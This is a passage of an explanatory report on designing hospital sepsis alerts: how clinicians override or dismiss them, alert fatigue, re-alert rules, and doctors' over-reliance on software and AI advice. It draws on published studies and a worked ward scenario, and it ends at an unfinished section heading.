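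The screen should also show what each choice does to later alerts. At Penn State's Hershey Medical Center, a pop-up offered several reasons why a patient did not need sepsis treatment. Choosing one silenced the alert for a time, but the screen didn't show this. Hijjawi and Ssentongo (2026), in *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, surveyed the hospital's trainee doctors in March 2022. Of the 80 who knew the alert, 36 did not know how to silence it. They could have learned this from a line such as "This alert will return at 06:00 unless his condition changes."

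### Interruptive or passive display

*Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* classifies alerts by how much they interrupt work. A clinician can keep working without responding to a passive alert, such as the TREWS flag. A soft stop is a pop-up that the clinician can close without making a decision. A hard stop blocks further work until the clinician responds.

The Penn State alert was a soft stop that appeared when a doctor opened the chart of a patient who met its criteria. Of the 80 trainees, 62 found it unhelpful. Of the 67 who criticised the alert or the treatment tool that came with it, half said that opening the chart was the wrong moment, and 40% wanted an alert that did not interrupt them. Only 14% of the hospital's trainees answered the survey, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply. But *Electronic Strategies for Tailored Exercise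 to Prevent Falls*, written by the developers of a falls-prevention alert, reaches a similar conclusion about timing. It attributes frequent cancellations partly to a pop-up that demanded action at the start of the visit, and favours early alerts that clinicians can act on later.

A passive flag avoids this problem, but clinicians can be slow to answer it. Clinicians evaluated 54% of the TREWS alerts on patients with sepsis within an hour and 74% within three hours. Nearly half of these patients still had an unanswered flag after an hour, the ideal limit for giving antibiotics in septic shock or probable sepsis. Some clinicians may have started treatment without answering the flag.

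Research on prescribing alerts favours interruption, though not decisively. The 2025 review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found support for interruptive alerts in randomised trials, while the studies of passive alerts were all positive but not randomised. In the one relevant sepsis trial, Tarabichi and colleagues combined a passive flag for the physician with a message to a pharmacist, and patients received antibiotics sooner. A passive flag may be enough when a second person can follow it up.

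A sensible design starts with a flag and sends a message only if nobody responds to it within 15 minutes. If the patient's blood pressure is already low enough to suggest shock, the software should send the message at once.

### Hard stops

A trial at two teaching hospitals in Philadelphia in 2006 and 2007 shows that a hard stop can be both effective and dangerous. It tested alerts about a dangerous interaction between the blood thinner warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. One group of clinicians got a near-hard stop, which required them to call the pharmacy to continue with the prescription, according to HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good?* The control group got an ordinary warning that was easy to override. Clinicians abandoned the order after 57.2% of the 194 near-hard stops, compared with 13.5% of the 148 ordinary warnings.

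The university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the hard-stop group had waited for a drug they needed, two of them for the antibiotic. None came to harm, according to Penn Medicine.

The trial suggests that blocking a clinician's work changes behaviour but can also delay care. That delay is likely to be more harmful in sepsis. A medication alert blocks a risky order, which can usually be withheld safely for a while, but a sepsis alert is meant to start treatment. If it blocks the chart, the doctor can't read the patient's allergies or order antibiotics until they respond to the alert. It may also interrupt a doctor who opened the chart for another urgent reason.

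Some clinicians accept hard stops for critical events. Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 15 prescribing clinicians at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*. The clinicians wanted the degree of interruption to match the danger, but they said that sepsis alerts were rarely accurate and rarely told them anything new. Clinicians in the middle of urgent work said they might click through an alert without reading it, so many answers to a hard stop would probably come from clinicians who hadn't read it.

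A sepsis alert should not block the chart or any treatment order. One defensible exception is requiring a doctor to answer an open alert before discharging the patient, because a discharge can usually wait a minute. Even then, the doctor must be able to answer "not sepsis."

### Reasons for dismissing an alert

A hospital may learn little by asking clinicians why they override alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* describes about 4.2 million medication alerts that clinicians overrode at two Saudi hospitals. Each alert offered a menu of 11 reasons. Clinicians gave no reason for 37.7% of the overrides. For another 43.3%, they chose "physician approved override", which does not explain why the physician approved it. They entered free text for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those entries were nonsense, such as a row of Cs.

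Clinicians can also give a plausible reason for a bad decision. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers examined 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts in primary care and judged 158 of them inappropriate. The most common reason, given for 44% of overrides, was "will monitor as recommended". Clinicians chose "other" 98 times but added an explanation only 18 times.

A doctor who overrides an alert with "will monitor" is promising to do something later. The same is true of "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", the most common reason for overriding the blood pressure alert. Sepsis software can make such a promise useful by attaching a time to it. A doctor who wants to watch the patient should choose "not sure yet" and set a time for the alert to return.

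Sepsis alerts are much rarer than medication alerts. Nurses in the COMPOSER study received fewer than two a month, so requiring a reason for each dismissal would add little work. The system can reasonably require one coded reason and leave free text optional. A short list of reasons will get better answers if each choice visibly affects what happens next.

| Reason | Effect on later alerts |
|---|---|
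| Another cause explains the findings | The alert returns after four hours, or sooner with new evidence |
| These readings are normal for this patient | The alert returns if the readings move away from the patient's baseline |
| The reading was wrong | The software recalculates the score when staff take a new reading |
| Treatment for sepsis has started | The software checks that treatment continues, and stops asking about the diagnosis |
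| Comfort care only | No further sepsis alerts unless the care plan changes |

Khan and Schnipper suggest that a clinician could change the alert's blood pressure limit for a particular patient, such as one with severe heart failure whose blood pressure is always about 90/50. The Penn State list lacked an option for patients already on treatment. Of the 67 critics, 46 complained about alerts on such patients and 23 asked for the option.

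If a doctor has no time to pick a reason, the alert should stay open. The doctor can still use the chart, and a colleague can answer the alert.

### A dismissal at 02:00

Suppose a 44-year-old man is on a surgical ward the night after a bowel operation. At 01:45 his sepsis score crosses the alert threshold. His nurse finds a fast pulse and calls the on-call doctor, who examines him. He has a high white cell count but no fever, and the surgery could explain both the pulse and the count.

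At 02:00 the doctor chooses "not sepsis", then "another cause explains the findings". She accepts the 06:00 reassessment proposed on the screen and orders a lactate measurement to be safe. Her decision is reasonable, but the patient resembles those whose true alerts clinicians dismissed most often in the TREWS study, because he is under 70, he lacks most of the typical signs, and it is night.

Under the hospital's rule, while a dismissal is in force, the software sends a new alert if a lactate result is above 2.0 mmol/L and either the patient had no raised result when the clinician dismissed the alert, or the level has since risen by at least 1.0 mmol/L. Henry and colleagues used the 2.0 cut-off to define the typical signs. The required rise is an invented figure that a hospital would need to test on its own records.

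At 02:50 the laboratory reports a lactate of 3.1. The software alerts the nurse and the doctor again, showing the new result and that the doctor dismissed the alert at 02:00 because of the patient's recent surgery. The doctor is in the operating theatre and doesn't answer. At 03:05 the alert goes to a senior physician, who examines the patient at 03:20, suspects that his bowel is leaking, orders cultures and antibiotics, and calls the surgeon.

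With an eight-hour silencing period and no exceptions, the software could not have alerted anyone again until 09:45, nearly seven hours after the lactate result. A careful doctor would probably have looked up the result before then, but an exception protects the patient when the doctor is too busy to do so.

If the lactate had been normal, the alert would have stayed closed until 06:00. The four-hour limit is a judgement based on evidence that harm was clearest when antibiotics were delayed by more than six hours. It leaves up to two hours to examine the patient and start treatment before the six-hour mark. The alert would also return while the doctor who knows him is still on duty, if her shift ends at 08:00. If a reassessment is due after a shift ends, the software should assign it to the incoming doctor.

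A re-alert needs to contain new information. The pop-up that TREWS replaced reappeared when a physician opened the chart, even if the physician had already recorded that the patient did not have sepsis. One physician told Henry and colleagues that it was "irritating" because it kept telling doctors to reorder the lactate. Lactate can rise for reasons other than sepsis, such as liver disease or surgery, so before a hospital switches on its re-alert rule, it should count how many false alerts the rule would add.

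An order for a lactate or blood culture should pause the sepsis alert only until the result arrives. Khan and Schnipper report a suggestion that the alert should not appear once a clinician has placed such an order, because the order shows that the clinician already knows of the problem. That would spare doctors many redundant alerts, but ordering a test does not settle the diagnosis, and for this man it would have silenced the software just before the result that mattered.

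### Pre-selected treatment orders

When a clinician confirms an alert, the quickest way to start treatment is with a set of orders on the same screen. In *Optimizing Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Prescribing*, a 2026 usability test of an alert for children's respiratory infections, participants disliked interruptions but liked that they could change the order and enter a diagnosis inside the alert. At Penn State, the sepsis order tool took several steps. Only nine of the 80 trainees had ever used it, and 20 of the 67 critics called it cumbersome.

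Deciding which orders the software should select in advance is harder. A pre-selected order goes through unless the clinician removes it, so disagreeing takes extra work. The TREWS figures are a reason for caution about pre-selecting orders. Clinicians confirmed 10,644 alerts, but only 5,388 of the patients involved, about half, had sepsis by the researchers' criteria. Some of the others may have had infections that early treatment kept from getting worse, but many probably did not need the full treatment bundle.

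On-screen recommendations can influence prescribing. Medical Economics (2025) reports on trials of an alert that told doctors their patient's actual risk and advised those treating low-risk patients to consider a narrower antibiotic. Appropriate antibiotic selection improved by 35% for abdominal infections and 28% for skin and soft tissue infections, compared with hospitals that did not use the alerts. A badly chosen default could also influence prescribing, and so harm patients.

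A hospital can reasonably pre-select blood cultures and a lactate measurement, which carry little risk. It should let the clinician select antibiotics and large volumes of fluid, with the dose already calculated from the patient's weight and kidney function. This also fits the guidelines' advice to investigate first when sepsis is only possible.

### Whether a nurse may dismiss an alert

Nurses using TREWS could assess a flagged patient and escalate to a prescriber, but only prescribers could place orders from the page. Nurses using COMPOSER had more authority because they could answer that there was no suspected infection. No study has compared the two arrangements directly.

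If nurses can only escalate, every false alert reaches a physician. At Penn State, where doctors received the pop-up, 27 of the 80 trainees said that nurses also contacted them about it. If nurses can dismiss any alert, the physician may never hear about a patient with unusual symptoms. Physicians can also dismiss alerts wrongly, as they did 712 times in the TREWS study.

A middle course is to let nurses dismiss alerts for reasons they can verify, such as a faulty reading or a comfort care plan. A nurse who has examined the patient and doubts the alert could postpone it once, for up to an hour, and a second alert would go to the physician. The physician should decide whether another illness explains the findings, because that is a diagnosis. Hospitals where experienced nurses already screen for sepsis might give them wider authority, if local rules on nursing practice allow it.

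### Treating a patient without an alert

Clinicians also need to be able to override the software when it gives no alert. TREWS did not flag 1,772 (18%) of the 9,805 patients with sepsis. Other systems miss more, and some patients have no usable score when they arrive. Treating patients without an alert should be as easy as treating those with one.

Trainees at Penn State could open the sepsis order tool from the ordinary order menu, but only 17 of the 80 knew this. A doctor who believes the orders come only with an alert has to find each one separately, which takes extra time while the patient is very ill. A better design puts a "suspect sepsis" button on every patient's chart. It should open the same orders, notify the same people and start the same checks on treatment as a confirmed alert. Nurses should also be able to press it to call a physician to the bedside without ordering any drugs.

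Order sets can delay treatment if they require proof of sepsis first. For example, an order set might not open until the doctor has entered two signs of inflammation and a failing organ, because the hospital's quality report uses those criteria. A doctor who suspects sepsis in an elderly woman with a normal temperature and new confusion may not be able to enter them yet. The hospital can collect that information after treatment has started.

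A poorly chosen target can have a similar effect. If a hospital judges staff by the time from alert to antibiotics, patients without an alert don't count toward the target, and a busy team has a reason to see them last. Measuring from the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, whether or not the software raised an alert, removes that incentive.

### When a treatment target makes an override costly

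A dismiss button gives clinicians little freedom if they may be questioned for using it. If a hospital's quality department emails doctors after every dismissal but never after a confirmation, a doctor who thinks a patient has heart failure may confirm the sepsis alert and order the treatment bundle to avoid having to defend a dismissal. The fluid in the bundle could then make the heart failure worse.

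If confirming an alert commits the doctor to the whole bundle, dismissing the alert may be the easiest way to avoid one part. Henry and colleagues suspected that physicians might dismiss true alerts on patients with heart failure, kidney disease or chronic lung disease because they did not want to give the required fluid. The risk of dismissal was 8% higher for these patients, but the confidence interval ran from 3% lower to 22% higher, so the result is inconclusive.

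The other evidence for bundle pressure comes from interviews. Several TREWS users feared that regulators might use such systems to standardise care even when a clinician disagreed, which could lead to overtreatment. At Brigham and Women's, a member of one of the committees that approve alerts told Khan and Schnipper that one reason for adding interruptive alerts was fear of a citation from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. These are the views of a few people at two hospitals and don't show how often such pressure changes treatment.

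The override controls should separate the diagnosis from the treatment. A doctor should be able to confirm that a patient probably has sepsis, order antibiotics, and reduce or decline the recommended fluid by choosing a reason such as heart failure. The software should save that reason automatically so the doctor doesn't have to justify the decision again on a separate quality form.

Before launch, the hospital can follow one confirmed alert and one dismissed alert through to the end and count the clicks, forms, phone calls and emails each causes. If one response creates much more work than the other, the hospital should fix that before drawing conclusions from how often clinicians choose each.

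## Reducing alert fatigue

Clinicians who ignore sepsis alerts may be too busy with other tasks, may have stopped noticing a familiar pop-up, or may have learned that the alert is usually wrong. Each cause needs a different remedy, and a hospital that chooses the wrong remedy can lose true alerts without making clinicians more attentive.

### Three explanations for ignored alerts

Overload occurs when a clinician has too many demands on her attention to tell useful alerts from useless ones. A nurse with six patients, a beeping infusion pump and a drug warning on the screen may close a sepsis alert without taking it in. Habituation develops over time, as seeing the same message in the same colours makes it easier to ignore. A reasoned discount occurs when staff give less weight to an alert because it has usually been wrong.

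| Explanation | What the hospital's data would show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | Staff miss more true alerts when they have complex patients or several alerts at once | Cut the total number of alerts, including those unrelated to sepsis |
| Habituation | Response peaks after launch and then declines, although accuracy hasn't changed | Change how the alert looks, or retire it |
| Reasoned discount | Response is lowest on units where most alerts are false, even on quiet shifts | Make the alert more accurate |

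Discounting alerts can still harm patients if staff do it without looking at the patient. People sometimes respond to an alarm about as often as it is right, a habit called probability matching. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) suggest this as a possible reason for low response rates in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. A doctor who knows that 13% of alerts are correct might act on roughly 13% of them, with little idea which ones are correct.

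### Alert volume and repetition

Ancker and colleagues tested for overload and habituation in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, they received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, with a 30% relative drop for each additional reminder. If a clinician who averages three reminders a visit accepts 20% of them, one who averages four would accept about 14%.

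Repetition had a similar effect. About a quarter of the reminders repeated an earlier one to the same clinician about the same patient in the same year. For every five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats, acceptance was 10% lower in relative terms. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference to acceptance.

The researchers found little sign of habituation. They followed six new reminders over time, and only the one for flu vaccination had an early peak in acceptance followed by a fall. By late in the season, many patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere.

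Ancker and colleagues interpret their results as support for alert overload, but the results fit about as well with clinicians having good reasons to dismiss the reminders. When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode 87.9% of its repeats, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted it the first time. A doctor with a good reason to decline a test in March probably still has that reason in June. The study also compares clinicians with one another, so it can't show that a particular doctor would accept more alerts after receiving fewer.

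Other evidence is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a study of alerts about recruiting patients to a clinical trial, where the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, which is consistent with habituation. They also cite a review that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share overridden. In the TREWS study, clinicians who had answered another sepsis alert in the past 30 days were less likely to dismiss a true one, which is hard to explain by simple habituation. The case for reducing repeated alerts is reasonably good, but nobody has shown which mechanism matters most for sepsis alerts.

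### Why a high override rate does not prove fatigue

Clinicians override most medication alerts. A review of 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts estimated an average override rate of 79.8% (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*). A review of medication alerts in general found rates from 46.2% to 96.2% across 23 studies (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*).

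It is much less clear whether those overrides were mistakes. In the studies Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. The range partly reflects the type of alert. Most overrides of drug-allergy warnings were appropriate, while the results for drug-interaction warnings ranged from 0% to 95%. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* examined 382 alerts about 20 drugs and found only 28 clinically relevant. The study chose drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts may well be higher across all drugs.

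The override rate for sepsis alerts also doesn't measure whether clinicians dismiss the right ones. At Michigan's PPV of 13%, 87 of every 100 alerts are false. If clinicians at one hospital examined every patient and dismissed only the false alerts, the hospital would report an override rate of 87%. A hospital where clinicians dismissed 87 of every 100 alerts at random would report the same rate, although they would have dismissed about 11 of the 13 true alerts.

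A hospital can tell these situations apart by calculating the dismissal rate separately for true and false alerts. In a rough version of this calculation using the TREWS figures, clinicians dismissed about 29% of the alerts they answered for patients with sepsis and about 75% of those they answered for other patients. They were clearly distinguishing between patients, though they still dismissed too many true alerts. If the dismissal rate for true alerts rose over time while the rate for false alerts stayed the same, fatigue would be a plausible explanation.

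*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave a way to measure alert fatigue, which was to count alerts. Only three of the 22 reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate. Ray and colleagues propose defining fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after accounting for other causes. Their measure still needs testing, as they acknowledge, but it is a better target than the override rate, which a hospital could lower by pressing staff to accept false alerts.

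### Complaints about sepsis alerts

Much of the evidence on sepsis alert fatigue comes from clinicians' own reports. In the Penn State survey by Hijjawi and Ssentongo, which few trainees answered, 50 of the 80 respondents who knew the alert said that excessive alerts were causing fatigue. Of the 67 respondents who criticized the alert, 50 said it fired for patients who clearly did not have sepsis, 45 said it fired too often, and 59 agreed with a plan to switch it off temporarily.

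The most common complaint was about accuracy, which suggests that trainees discounted the alert because they had reason to doubt it as much as because they were overloaded. The alert relied on general signs of inflammation, and the survey ran in March 2022, when many patients had COVID-19 and similar symptoms. Many trainees still liked the idea of a sepsis alert, and 50 of the 92 respondents agreed that a well-designed tool could improve care.

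The clinicians Khan and Schnipper interviewed in Boston rarely learned anything new from sepsis alerts, but they felt that an alert for such a dangerous condition should miss few cases, even if that meant false alarms. Staff may tolerate a fairly low positive predictive value (PPV) if they sometimes learn something new from the alerts.

Asking staff whether they feel fatigued can also mislead. In the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant reported no fatigue because the record system's alerts were so ineffective that staff didn't rely on them. A satisfaction survey could count that response as a success.

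Fatigue can build quickly when the mix of patients changes. The University of Michigan paused its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses reported too many alerts, according to EHRIntelligence. A hospital needs someone with the authority to pause alerts within days.

### Withholding alerts once treatment has started

Alerts for patients already being treated for sepsis are usually the safest to cut, and they can be a large share of the total. *Do Customized Electronic Health Records-Based Sepsis Alerts Help Clinicians Treat Suspected Sepsis* describes 7,084 emergency patients with suspected sepsis, 22% of whom had an alert only after a clinician had ordered antibiotics. The alert did not lead clinicians to order antibiotics sooner. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* reports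 that alerts in a children's intensive care unit often came after bedside staff had recognised severe sepsis.

*Alert to Action* (Fixler, Oliaro and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ochsner Health, a hospital system in the southern United States, added rules to its version of Epic's sepsis alert to withhold pop-ups for patients already on antibiotics. Even so, of the 237 patients whose screening answers all pointed to sepsis during six months at 14 facilities, staff recorded 182 as already receiving appropriate management. The rules may have missed many treated patients, or staff may have picked "appropriate management" because it was the easiest answer.

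Withholding alerts whenever a patient has a recent antibiotic order endangers patients who are taking antibiotics for something other than sepsis. The man on the surgical ward might have had a dose before his bowel operation to prevent infection, and this rule would then have suppressed the alert on the night his bowel leaked. The hospital should therefore withhold alerts only when a clinician has recorded suspected sepsis and ordered treatment for it, and resume them if the patient's lactate rises or blood pressure falls.

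Once treatment has started, the software can limit its messages to steps that staff have missed. Such pages improved completion of the treatment bundle in the trial by Leisman, Deng and colleagues. In the 35-day pilot in *Design and Implementation of a Real-time Monitoring Platform for Optimal Sepsis Care*, an emergency department's system sent only 371 pages, or 0.79 per attending physician's shift. Of 70 survey responses, 61 rated the pages helpful or better, and one physician reported ordering blood cultures that the team had forgotten.

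### Removing alerts that nobody acts on

Removing useless alerts has a measurable but modest effect on how staff respond to the rest. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after their hospital removed irrelevant drug alerts. Part of that fall is automatic, because removing alerts that everyone overrides lowers the override rate even if nobody becomes more attentive.

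Hospitals struggle to retire alerts. The committee members Khan and Schnipper interviewed were reluctant to add pop-ups but seldom changed or removed old ones. One described a preference for "over alerting" rather than "under alerting". Changing an alert could also take months. An information systems specialist considered an alert very good if clinicians accepted it even 20% of the time. A simple answer is to give every alert an expiry date, after which it switches off unless someone presents evidence for keeping it.

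Before removing an alert, the hospital should look for a faulty trigger. In the children's intensive care unit, routine respiratory treatments set off about 15% of the sepsis alerts. Ignoring readings taken during those treatments would remove many false alerts, but the software could then miss a child whose breathing worsened during treatment. Taking another reading soon after treatment would limit that risk.

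Removing an alert completely poses the most risk to the few patients for whom it worked. If staff act on 3% of alerts, a clinician should read those cases before the hospital removes the alert. The team may already have been treating all of those patients, or the alert may have caught someone nobody else had noticed. After removal, the hospital can also keep calculating the score without alerting staff, and count the flagged patients who waited many hours for antibiotics.

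### Grading alerts by urgency

A graded system interrupts clinicians only for the patients at highest risk. Ochsner sorted patients into four risk categories and showed pop-ups for the top two. Fixler and colleagues report that 16.5% of sepsis alerts led to action, compared with 8.4% to 12.1% for all alerts at Ochsner. This comparison doesn't show that grading made clinicians more responsive, because the 16.5% is 39 of the 237 patients for whom the screener had already answered yes to all three questions about sepsis. Staff began 1,959 screenings, and only about 2% ended with the sepsis protocol.

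Grading alerts reduces interruptions but makes staff more likely to miss sepsis in patients in the middle band. If Mass General Brigham sent pop-ups only above its higher threshold and used a quiet flag between its two thresholds, it would spare staff 117 false interruptions per 1,000 encounters. The seven patients with sepsis in that band would then depend on someone reading the flag. Many may be in early sepsis, when an alert could be most useful, so a charge nurse should review the middle band at fixed times each shift.

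Ochsner also silenced the nurse's alert for 24 hours after a "no" to any of the three screening questions, so a patient who looked well in the morning and developed sepsis at midday would get no second nursing alert that day.

### Sending each alert to fewer people

Sending each alert to more people adds messages without identifying more patients. If Michigan's 25 newly flagged patients per shift each triggered messages to a nurse, a charge nurse and a physician, staff would receive 75 messages. If the software messaged the nurse first, and the other two only when the nurse didn't respond in time, staff would receive 35 messages if nurses answered four in five alerts in time: 25 to nurses and 10 about the five unanswered alerts.

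Alerting staff one at a time disadvantages patients whose nurse is busy, because the next person hears about them later. For suspected shock, the software should therefore notify everyone at once. SCREEN is another reason for caution about reducing the number of recipients, since its alert went to several people and lowered mortality. Results from the Columbia trials, one of which is listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, should show whether having fewer recipients delays treatment.

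### Passive display

In Alberta, Canada, emergency prescribers reported that a sepsis pop-up appeared too often and for the wrong patients. A review found that they habitually dismissed it instead of acting on it, so it kept firing, according to Connect Care's *ED/UCC Adult Sepsis OPA Improvements* (2026). On 7 July 2026, the province's record system replaced the pop-up with a passive flag in their workspaces. Prescribers can now leave the chart without answering. Those who do respond can document one of two reasons: they do not suspect sepsis, or the patient is receiving palliative or comfort care.

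Connect Care reports no results for the change. The change will almost certainly reduce interruptions, but it could also delay care for patients whose physician is away from the screen or has stopped looking at the flags. Passive display also makes fatigue harder to detect. Clinicians no longer have to dismiss anything, so the override rate may fall even if they ignore every flag. A hospital that makes this change should compare how long untreated patients with sepsis wait for antibiotics before and after it.

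### What to measure

Four measures cover both the burden on staff and its consequences for patients.

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Alerts per clinician per shift | Every alert the person receives, on any subject, with sepsis alerts shown separately |
| Repeats per patient | Sepsis alerts after the first, separating those with new findings from those without |
| Time to response | Minutes from the alert to a bedside examination or treatment order, with unanswered alerts included |
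| Response to true alerts | The share of untreated patients with sepsis whom staff assess and treat in time, by shift and unit |

A hospital should count all the alerts its clinicians receive, not only those for sepsis and stroke, because overload comes from the total. Khan and Schnipper cite a health system where pop-ups appeared 53,106 times a month on inpatient units and took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time. That is just under five seconds per pop-up, long enough to close it but not to assess a patient. Averages can hide bad shifts, so the hospital should also report alert counts for the busiest tenth of shifts.

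Repeat alerts can add substantially to the workload. In *Automated electronic medical record sepsis detection in the emergency department*, 795 patients generated 1,224 alerts in three months, with as many as six for one patient. In the children's intensive care unit, the alert kept returning if a nurse left the screening form incomplete. Training or a shorter form might prevent those repeats without changing the alert threshold.

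Measures of response time should include when the patient was treated, not just when a clinician acknowledged the alert. *Testing modes of computerized sepsis alert notification delivery systems* reports a small trial, stopped early, in which 48 alerts were sent through the health record or by pager. The median time to acknowledgement was 169 minutes through the record and 102 minutes by pager, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some clinicians acknowledged the alert only after completing the treatment bundle, so they were recorded as slow to respond even though their patients had already received care.

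Response to true alerts is the most important of the four measures and the hardest to calculate, because someone has to check the records to determine which patients had sepsis. Dividing the results by unit and shift also leaves few patients in each group. Michigan's model would correctly flag about 210 patients a month. Across ten units and two shifts, that is about ten per group, and a response rate of 70% among ten patients has a margin of error of nearly 30 percentage points. Three months of data would cut the margin to about 16 points. Most hospitals should therefore report this measure quarterly and combine similar units.

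A hospital should start recording these figures as soon as the alert goes live, so it has the baseline Ray and colleagues recommend. If response to true alerts later falls, the pattern can help identify the cause. A fall confined to shifts with many alerts suggests overload, and the hospital should cut alerts of every kind. A steady decline on all units, with no change in PPV, suggests habituation. If response is poor mainly on units where few alerts are correct, those units need a higher threshold or a better model. Staffing shortages can produce similar patterns, so the hospital should check the rotas before it changes the software.

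## Preventing over-reliance on the software

Physicians override a sepsis alert only if they suspect it is wrong, and those who over-rely on the software do not suspect this. They treat a patient because of a false alert, or leave one untreated because no alert came, and may feel that the decision was their own.

### Why the power to override is not enough

Suppose a 58-year-old man comes to an emergency department five weeks after a knee replacement. He is breathless, with a fast pulse, low blood pressure and a slight fever, and the software raises a sepsis alert. The doctor, who has eleven other patients, could dismiss the alert in seconds, but everything she can see fits sepsis, so she orders antibiotics and two litres of fluid and moves on. The man actually has a blood clot in his lungs. The antibiotics won't treat it, the fluid may strain his heart further, and the next doctor may accept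 the diagnosis of sepsis without looking for another cause.

False sepsis alerts lead to more unneeded antibiotics, which are a harm even when nobody misses a diagnosis. Unneeded antibiotics were already common before hospitals had this software, because doctors treat sepsis on suspicion. *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making* cites an estimate that more than 98% of newborns treated on suspicion of sepsis get antibiotics they don't need, or get them for too long.

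A hospital can increase over-reliance by expecting the software to save time. *Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation* describes judges who were supposed to read each case file, reach a conclusion and then compare it with an AI recommendation. Under time pressure, they often followed the recommendation without reading the file separately. If a hospital cuts staff time because the software now screens for sepsis, staff have less time to catch the software's mistakes.

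### When no alert arrives

Clinicians can also rely too much on the absence of an alert. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient may see a low score and decide that the patient can wait.

A low score should give little reassurance. In Michigan's figures, at the threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases, the Epic model leaves about 812 of every 1,000 scored patients unflagged, and 16 of them have sepsis. The absence of an alert therefore lowers the average patient's chance of sepsis from 4.1% to about 2%. A patient who already worries the nurse has a higher chance to begin with, so the absence of an alert should not be enough to rule out sepsis. If a patient has no usable score, the absence of an alert gives no information about their risk.

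Even so, about 98% of Michigan's unflagged patients don't have sepsis. Staff who trust the absence of an alert are nearly always right, and get little practice at noticing the exceptions. Most alerts are false, so staff learn to distrust them. Relying too much on the absence of an alert may therefore be a greater danger with sepsis software than relying too much on alerts, although researchers have mostly studied what happens when clinicians receive wrong advice.

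### Experiments with wrong advice

Doctors who have learned about AI's weaknesses can still follow its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on large language models, the AI behind chatbots, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases.

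Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The advice was optional, but about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

That average covers all six cases. If the errors did no harm in the three cases with correct advice, the gap in the other three was about 28 points. But some of that gap may come from help that the second group never received. Because both groups had advice, the trial can't show how much worse these physicians did than they would have done alone.

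A larger trial using sepsis cases did include unaided decisions. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, asked 228 US critical care physicians to choose fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for up to six difficult patients. The AI advice came from a real model that often did badly on such patients. A panel of five specialists had already rated every possible treatment plan.

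Unaided physicians chose one of the best plans in 47.1% of decisions. Those who saw a single recommended treatment did so in 56.3%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Always following the recommendation would have given 31.8%, so these physicians clearly did not just obey the software. But they chose the exact plan it recommended far more often than unaided physicians did (26.8% against 8.0%), and poor advice did not influence them significantly less than good advice. Adjusting the recommendations seems to have protected them. When the advice was poor, they often moved one step away from it, for example by accepting the fluid but changing the vasopressor, and those adjusted plans were much more likely to be among the best.

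Doctors also catch most large errors when they have time to look. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a chart, a monitor and an actor playing the nurse. Each physician treated six patients with sepsis and received two unsafe AI recommendations, which the researchers had written with extreme doses. Physicians said they would stop 83% of these. The study's headline figure of 92% also counts cases where they asked for a senior opinion.

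That leaves roughly one in six unsafe recommendations that a physician would have let through, even with no time pressure. The errors were also fairly plain. The companion paper *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* reports 93% agreement with the safe and unsafe ratings when the researchers tested the cases on other doctors. A sepsis alert for a man with a clot in his lungs is much harder to recognise as wrong.

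In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

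Experience helped there, but it isn't a dependable safeguard. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians agreed with software's predictions of hospital admission an average of 86% of the time, even when the software was wrong. Those with more years of practice agreed more often, though with only ten people, that pattern could be chance.

### Whether urgency increases over-reliance

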